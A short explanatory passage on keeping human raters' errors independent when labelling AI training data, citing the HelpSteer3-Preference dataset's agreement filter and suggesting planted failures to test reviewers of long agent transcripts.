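Several precautions keep raters' errors varied. The team can divide its training examples into two sets, give each set to half of the raters, and have people from both halves judge the shared outputs. Raters can submit their own verdicts before any discussion. The team should also keep dissenting ratings. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public preference dataset, collected three to five ratings for each pair of answers and kept only the three that agreed most. This filter removes careless ratings, but it would also remove the rating of someone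 who noticed an error that everyone else missed. An expert should read some of these outliers before the team discards them.

Long agent transcripts usually have a single reader, so there is no panel to weaken. But if every reader had the same blind spot, the same kind of failure would get through across the whole queue, which is a good reason to plant kinds of failure that the feedback has never covered.
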